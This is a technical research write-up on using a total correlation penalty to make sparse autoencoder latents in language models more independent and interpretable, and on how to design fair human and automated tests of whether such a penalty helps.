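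On the larger Gemma 2 9B, the same setting raised the interpretability score by 8.6%, although training had not fully converged. The changes in phi across settings were small and mixed, so the gain in interpretability may have little to do with how often latents fire together.

Mean absolute phi is also a poor substitute for total correlation, because it gives too little weight to strong dependence. Suppose two latents each fire on 1 token in 320, the average rate here, and have a phi of 0.1. This pair adds 44 times as much to the mean as a pair with a phi of 0.00227, but its mutual information is about 400 times as large. A method could therefore lower mean absolute phi while raising total correlation, by weakening many slight correlations and strengthening a few large ones.

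### A prior with independent latents

A variational autoencoder's KL term includes total correlation, so adding this term to a sparse autoencoder might be a simple way to encourage independence between features. Baker and Li tested this with Top-K autoencoders on the small language model Pythia-70M.

If the latents have a fixed variance and the model doesn't sample from them, the KL term is half the sum of their squared means. This penalty can encourage duplicate latents. A single latent with strength c adds c² to the sum, but two latents with the same direction can each have strength c/2 and together add c²/2. Splitting the latent therefore lowers the penalty, even though the two copies are completely dependent.

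With sampling, the noise changed which latents Top-K selected. In one model with noise of standard deviation 0.22, 71% of the latents selected in a typical pass would not have been selected without noise, and the share of variance explained fell from 0.90 to 0.47. In an earlier post on a one-layer language model, Baker, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the ordinary autoencoder was easier to interpret and had far fewer dead latents.

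### Designing a total correlation penalty

A discriminator like FactorVAE's could estimate the penalty if it worked on small groups of latents instead of the full code. Counting active latents would then reveal very little about whether a code had been shuffled. For a dictionary of 16,384 latents that each fire on 1 token in 256, each training step could work as follows:

1. Divide the latents at random into 512 groups of 32.
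2. Train the discriminator on each group. Its input should include which latents are in the group, so that one network can serve every group.
3. Add up the groups' estimated total correlations and multiply the sum by a weight.
4. Train the autoencoder to reduce the reconstruction error plus this penalty.

The rule that exactly 64 latents must be active creates only about a millionth of a bit of total correlation in a group of 32. If the estimates were exact, the sum of the groups' total correlations would be a lower bound on the total correlation of the dictionary.

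Small groups also miss much of the dependence between latents. Two particular latents share a group about once every 528 steps, and three particular latents only about once every 289,000, so the penalty would act mainly on pairs and almost never on an exclusive-or triple. Larger groups would capture more of this dependence, but their total correlation would be harder to estimate.

Even for pairs of latents, each batch contains little data. In a batch of 4,096 tokens, two independent latents fire together on 0.06 tokens on average. If they fire together ten times as often as they would by chance, the average is still 0.6. The discriminator would have to learn from many batches, and the autoencoder would keep changing during that time. Researchers could reserve some groups for latents that have often fired together, and use random groups to estimate the typical level of dependence.

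On/off values also make the encoder hard to train, because a small change in it usually leaves them unchanged and so gives no gradient. Cho and colleagues replace the step's gradient with that of a smooth function. The discriminator could instead take the latents' strengths as input, but then the autoencoder might make the discriminator less accurate by rescaling them, which doesn't change total correlation. Dividing each latent by its average strength when active would prevent this.

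#### Choosing the weight

Weights from other studies are not a useful guide, because the penalties have different scales. The binary autoencoder's weight is only 10⁻⁷, but it multiplies a sum of entropies as large as about 1,000 bits, and the reconstruction error is only between about 0.001 and 0.01. If total correlation is measured in bits, removing one bit lowers the overall loss only if it raises the reconstruction error by less than the weight.

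Researchers could try several penalty weights, increasing from zero until the reconstruction error has risen by a few percent. For each weight, they should measure total correlation on unseen text with a different estimator. Otherwise they can't tell whether the latents have become less dependent or the discriminator is just failing to detect their dependence.

### How the penalty can reward worse features

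Suppose "hospital" and "doctor" are each present on 10% of tokens and occur together on 8%. The section on meaning used these frequencies to show that three latents for combinations of the concepts can have a lower total correlation than two latents for the concepts themselves. Adding the reconstruction error shows when the three latents would give a lower training loss.

Suppose the concepts have directions at right angles, each with strength 1 when present. Each latent is either on or off, and adds a fixed vector when on. The last column gives the weight above which each code has a lower loss than separate latents.

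| What the latents represent | Total correlation | Squared error per token | Preferred above a weight of |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hospital" and "doctor" | 0.258 bits | 0 | – |
| "Both", "hospital only" and "doctor only" | 0.006 bits | 0 | 0 |
| "Hospital" with 0.8 of the doctor direction, and "doctor without hospital" | 0.003 bits | 0.016 | 0.063 |
| "Hospital or doctor", and a dead latent | 0 | 0.033 | 0.129 |

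If a third latent is available, any positive weight on the total correlation penalty favours the code for combinations. Someone who wants to find every mention of a doctor then has to check two latents. This code has no reconstruction error and is sparser, with an average of 0.12 active latents per token instead of 0.20. *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* argues that the usual L1 penalty already encourages latents to represent common combinations. A total correlation penalty would add to this pressure when the concepts occur together.

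With only two latents, a moderate weight favours absorption. The "hospital" latent also adds most of the doctor direction, even on tokens that don't mention a doctor, and the "doctor" latent fires only in the remaining cases. Merging the concepts into one latent gives a total correlation of zero but a larger error, so it is better than absorption only when the weight is above about 5.6.

Shuffling latents separately within each kind of text would help with unrelated features that occur together only because the corpus mixes code and prose. It would not fix the example of hospitals and doctors if they also occur together within each kind of text.

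#### Dead latents and noise

Dead latents add nothing to total correlation, so the penalty doesn't discourage them. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) combines a decorrelation penalty with one that grows without limit as a latent's variance approaches zero. For Gaussian latents with covariance matrix Σ, a single expression does both:

−½ log det Σ = TC − ½ Σᵢ log Var(zᵢ).

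The first term on the right discourages dependence and the second discourages constant latents. When latents are sparse, however, a variance penalty could also push rare but meaningful ones to fire more often. Requiring only a minimum firing rate, well below that of the rarest useful latents, would interfere less with them.

The autoencoder could also hide dependence by adding meaningless activity. Suppose that the "hospital" and "doctor" latents fire correctly but also fire very weakly on a random half of the tokens where they should be off. If the discriminator receives only on/off values, their total correlation falls from 0.258 to 0.004 bits, with almost no effect on the reconstruction. A limit on the number of active latents rules out this extreme case, but milder versions could remain. Counting a latent as on only when it noticeably affects the reconstruction would make this harder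 to do without worsening the reconstruction.

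## Testing whether a penalty made features easier to interpret

Researchers testing whether a penalty made features easier to interpret should choose a measure of interpretability before training. If they try five unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 23% chance that at least one shows a significant difference even if the penalty had no effect on interpretability. The choice also matters because the available measures often disagree.

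### The main kinds of test

In blind human labelling, people read texts that activate a latent and write a description of it. Someone else then uses the description to predict which unseen texts activate the latent. Latents from all the autoencoders should be shuffled together so that the labellers don't know which autoencoder each one came from. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers separately judged whether interpretations of 40 features were plausible, without seeing the automated scores. They agreed on 37, a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Both had experience with sparse autoencoders, so other raters might agree less often.

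Human labelling is slow, so most studies use automated explanation scores. One language model describes a latent from examples, and another, the judge, uses the description to predict where the latent fires. In detection, the judge decides whether the latent fires anywhere in a text. In fuzzing, it sees a text with some tokens marked and decides whether they fit the description. In simulation, it predicts how strongly the latent fires at every token. Researchers can check a judge against people on a small sample, as *C²R* did. Its judge matched human answers in 97.3% of cases, with a correlation of 0.74.

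Sparse probing, the concept-recognition test from the section on ICA, would reveal one way a total correlation penalty can backfire. In the earlier example, the latents for combinations of "hospital" and "doctor" are each easy to describe, but the best one finds only 80% of the tokens that mention a doctor.

Targeted intervention measures how selectively a latent changes the model's output, as in Mueller and colleagues' experiments. Sensitivity tests measure whether a latent fires on all the texts it should. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write ten new texts similar to those that activate a latent, then counted how many activated it. This could reveal absorption, which a total correlation penalty encourages. For example, a "dog" latent that doesn't fire on labradors may still have a good explanation score, but its sensitivity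 would fall if some of the new texts mentioned labradors.

Measures based on how often latents fire together are unsuitable for this test. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) scores a latent by taking pairs of inputs that activate it and dividing the number of active latents they share by the number active on either. Suppose 32 latents from a large dictionary are active on every input. If they fire independently, two inputs that activate the same latent usually share only that one of the 63 active on either, for a score of 0.016. If latents always fire together in groups of four, the inputs usually share four of 60, for a score of 0.067. Removing this dependence would cut the score to about a quarter, whether or not the latents became easier to understand.

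### How much the tests disagree

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared how interpretable autoencoders were with how useful they were for steering, which means adding a latent's direction to a model's activations to push its writing towards a concept. They trained 90 autoencoders on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. A language model judged how well the steered text expressed the concept and followed the instructions, and how fluent it remained.

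The rank correlation between the automated interpretability score and the steering score was 0.30 (Kendall's tau), so the more interpretable autoencoder of a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Among autoencoders with similar sparsity, the average correlation was 0.17, and its confidence interval included zero. When Wang and colleagues selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, the correlation disappeared.

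Sensitivity is also partly separate from the automated interpretability score. Tian and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between the two in a dictionary of a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts. Poor imitations were not the main cause, because blinded annotators rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves. However, the test covered only about a fifth of the sampled latents, because the others fired too rarely or did not respond to shortened versions of their own examples.

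Results can also depend on the type of intervention. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) compared latents with ordinary neurons for removing a concept from a model. When the researchers weakened each activation according to how likely it was to come from the concept, the latents gave more precise results in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they set the relevant units to zero instead, the latents did better in only 19 of 40.

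Even a single type of score depends heavily on how researchers calculate it. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the corpus, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the descriptions, and the wording of the prompts. Together, these choices explained more of the variance in scores than the design of the autoencoder did. For three of the four scores tested, the ten best latents in one random draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. Averages over many latents were steadier. For example, the mean detection score on one model stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora. A study of a penalty should therefore use the same texts, models and prompts for every autoencoder, repeat the random draw, and compare averages.

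### A human study of a total correlation penalty

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could use the latents of a β-TCVAE, the variational autoencoder with a total correlation penalty. Participants saw a target image generated by the model and a second image they could change with sliders, one for each latent. They had to move the sliders until the images matched closely enough. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, this meant an overlap of 75%, and participants could skip an image after 45 seconds.

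Each model had five continuous latents. Fifteen people recruited online tested each model, each trying to rebuild seven images. The model labelled SS was a semi-supervised β-TCVAE that also received the digit's label during training, so participants had an extra control for choosing the digit.

| Model | Images rebuilt | Difficulty (1–7) | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.38 | 5.6 | 15.5 |
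| Ordinary VAE | 0.40 | 5.9 | 16.2 |
| InfoGAN | 0.51 | 5.7 | – |
| β-TCVAE | 0.61 | 5.0 | 25.4 |
| Semi-supervised β-TCVAE (SS) | 0.72 | 3.4 | 20.8 |

Because Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests, they set the significance threshold at p < 0.00011. The difference in completion rate between the plain autoencoder and SS did not meet it (p = 0.0006). The two models did differ significantly on a measure of how far participants were from the target over time (p < 0.0001).

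The evidence that the penalty itself helped is weaker. The most relevant comparison is between the β-TCVAE and the ordinary VAE, which differ only in the total correlation penalty. The published means and standard deviations give a p-value of about 0.06 for the difference between their completion rates, and about 0.02 for the difference between the β-TCVAE and the plain autoencoder.

The β-TCVAE also had the highest reconstruction error. When a model generates less varied images, participants have fewer possibilities to search and may find the target more easily by trial and error. Ross and colleagues point out that SS had a lower error than the β-TCVAE but was easier to use. But SS also had the digit control, so this comparison does not rule out that less varied images made the β-TCVAE easier to use.

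Interviews gave some evidence that the penalty made features easier to interpret. Ten students worked through three of the models while thinking aloud, and eight said the β-TCVAE was easier to understand than the plain autoencoder. When the β-TCVAE had ten latents instead of five, the students who labelled them marked three as doing nothing.

#### The task changed the result

In another task, Ross and colleagues showed participants an image or curve and asked them to guess whether one hidden latent was low, medium or high, with examples of each to help. They used this task only on artificial data, and compared a plain autoencoder, a VAE and a model whose latents were the true factors, but not the β-TCVAE. For each combination of task and dataset, 15 people tested all three models. The table gives the share of questions they answered correctly or images they rebuilt.

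| Data and task | Plain autoencoder | VAE | True factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, rebuild the target | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Shapes, guess one latent | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Curves, rebuild the target | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Curves, guess one latent | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

Scores for rebuilding the target differed clearly between the true factors and the plain autoencoder on both datasets (p < 0.0001). On the guessing task, no difference passed the strict threshold, and the plain autoencoder scored best on curves. Interviews suggested this was because people matched pictures by eye without working out what the latent did. Some true factors were also hard to judge from examples. For instance, a wave looks nearly the same at the lowest and highest values of its phase.

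Most tests of sparse autoencoders also examine one latent at a time. 16,384 sliders would be too many for a person to adjust, but in a similar task, people could read the descriptions of all the latents active on a token and pick the matching text from several options. This would test whether people can understand the whole code from descriptions of its individual latents.

### Comparing with random baselines

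Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values. In one version, the decoder directions never changed. In another, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The second version scored close to fully trained autoencoders in automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and targeted editing of facts (0.73 against 0.72).

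A cosine of 0.8 still leaves a lot of room to learn, so these results don't show that random directions are as good as trained ones. With completely fixed directions, the editing score fell to about 0.6, but the probing score could still match a trained autoencoder's. Probing therefore seems especially poor at detecting whether the directions are meaningful.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on language models with random weights can have explanation scores close to those for trained models. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tested measures on photographs with labelled concepts and found that only some clearly separated trained autoencoders from untrained ones and from random activations.

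A judge's score may also depend little on the explanation. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents. Texts that did not activate a latent had an average of 3.6 marked tokens, compared with 1.9 for texts that did. A rule that only counted marks, using the known number of marks in the non-activating texts, achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for language models that read the explanations.

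Chen found no sign that the language models were counting marks, but the result shows that a high score doesn't require a good explanation. One remedy is to swap the explanations between latents and score them again. On ordinary text excerpts, one judge's predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.33 when it had the right explanation and at 0.01 when it had another latent's.

### Setting up a fair comparison

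A study of a total correlation penalty needs at least four kinds of autoencoder:

1. An ordinary one with no penalty.
2. One with the total correlation penalty.
3. One with a sham penalty, which disturbs training to a similar extent without rewarding independence.
4. One with fixed random decoder directions.

All four kinds should use the same training text, the same number of latents and the same number of active latents per token. The number of latents matters because, in Tian and colleagues' tests, average sensitivity fell from about 0.93 with 65,000 latents to about 0.86 with a million. Each kind also needs several random seeds, as in the studies of VAEs, and using the same seeds for each kind removes some of the variation.

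Researchers could build a sham penalty from the gradient of the real one, which determines how training changes each latent on each token. Before applying the gradient, they would shuffle each latent's values among the tokens on which that latent is active. The changes to each latent would keep the same sizes but no longer depend on which other latents were active. Random changes partly cancel out over many steps, so the sham would probably need a larger weight, which researchers can raise until the reconstruction error equals that of the autoencoder with the real penalty. They also have to check that the sham leaves total correlation roughly unchanged.

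The ordinary autoencoder will probably reconstruct activations better than the penalised one. Stopping its training early, or training several versions with different errors, lets the two be compared at equal error. Dictionaries with equal error can still differ in quality. In an artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, three of four designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

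The penalty may also change how often latents fire, and rare latents may be easier or harder to label than common ones. Researchers should therefore compare latents with similar firing rates. They should also report the comparison across all latents, because the penalty may work partly by changing firing rates.

Evaluations need to count dead latents because a penalty can raise the average score by eliminating latents that are hard to label. Suppose 95% of the ordinary autoencoder's latents are live, and people can clearly label 70% of those. With the penalty, only 80% are live, but people can clearly label 80% of them. The share of live latents with clear labels has risen from 70% to 80%, but the share of the whole dictionary with clear labels has fallen from 66.5% to 64%.

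Finally, researchers need to measure every autoencoder's total correlation on unseen text, using a separate estimator, comparable groups of latents and a shuffled baseline, as earlier sections describe.

### How many latents to label

Suppose researchers expect the penalty to raise the share of clearly labelled latents from 70% to 80%. They want an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. If every latent were an independent observation, the number needed from each kind of autoencoder would be

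n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 290.

Latents from the same training run are not independent observations, because a lucky random seed can make many of them easier to interpret. Suppose the true share of clearly labelled latents varies between runs with a standard deviation of three percentage points. If researchers train one autoencoder with the penalty and one without, label 290 latents from each and ignore this variation, their chance of a false positive is about 20% instead of 5%.

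A better design is to train five autoencoders of each kind and compare the run averages with a t-test. This requires about 120 latents per run, or 600 for each kind, so comparing the ordinary, penalised and sham autoencoders would take 1,800 labels. Under the simple formula, halving the expected rise roughly quadruples the number of latents needed.

### What would show that lower total correlation caused the gain

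Several patterns would point to a different cause:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The sham penalty gives the same gain | A general effect of disturbing training or reconstructing less accurately |
| The gain appears, but total correlation on unseen text does not fall | Some other effect of the penalty |
| The gain disappears once firing rates are matched | A change in how often latents fire |
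| The gain disappears once dead latents are counted | The loss of latents that were hard to label |
| Labels improve, but sensitivity falls | Absorption |
| The automated score rises, but blind human labels do not improve | A flaw in the automated score |

The evidence would be most convincing if the real penalty lowered total correlation on unseen text and raised the share of clearly labelled latents, compared with both the ordinary and the sham autoencoders. This gain should hold across seeds at equal reconstruction error and sparsity, without a loss of sensitivity or more dead latents. Stronger penalties should produce larger gains, at least until reconstruction becomes poor. Reversing the penalty to encourage dependence should make the latents harder to label. A different way of lowering total correlation by the same amount should give a similar gain. Otherwise, the improvement could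 come from something specific to the penalty, such as its discriminator's effect on training.
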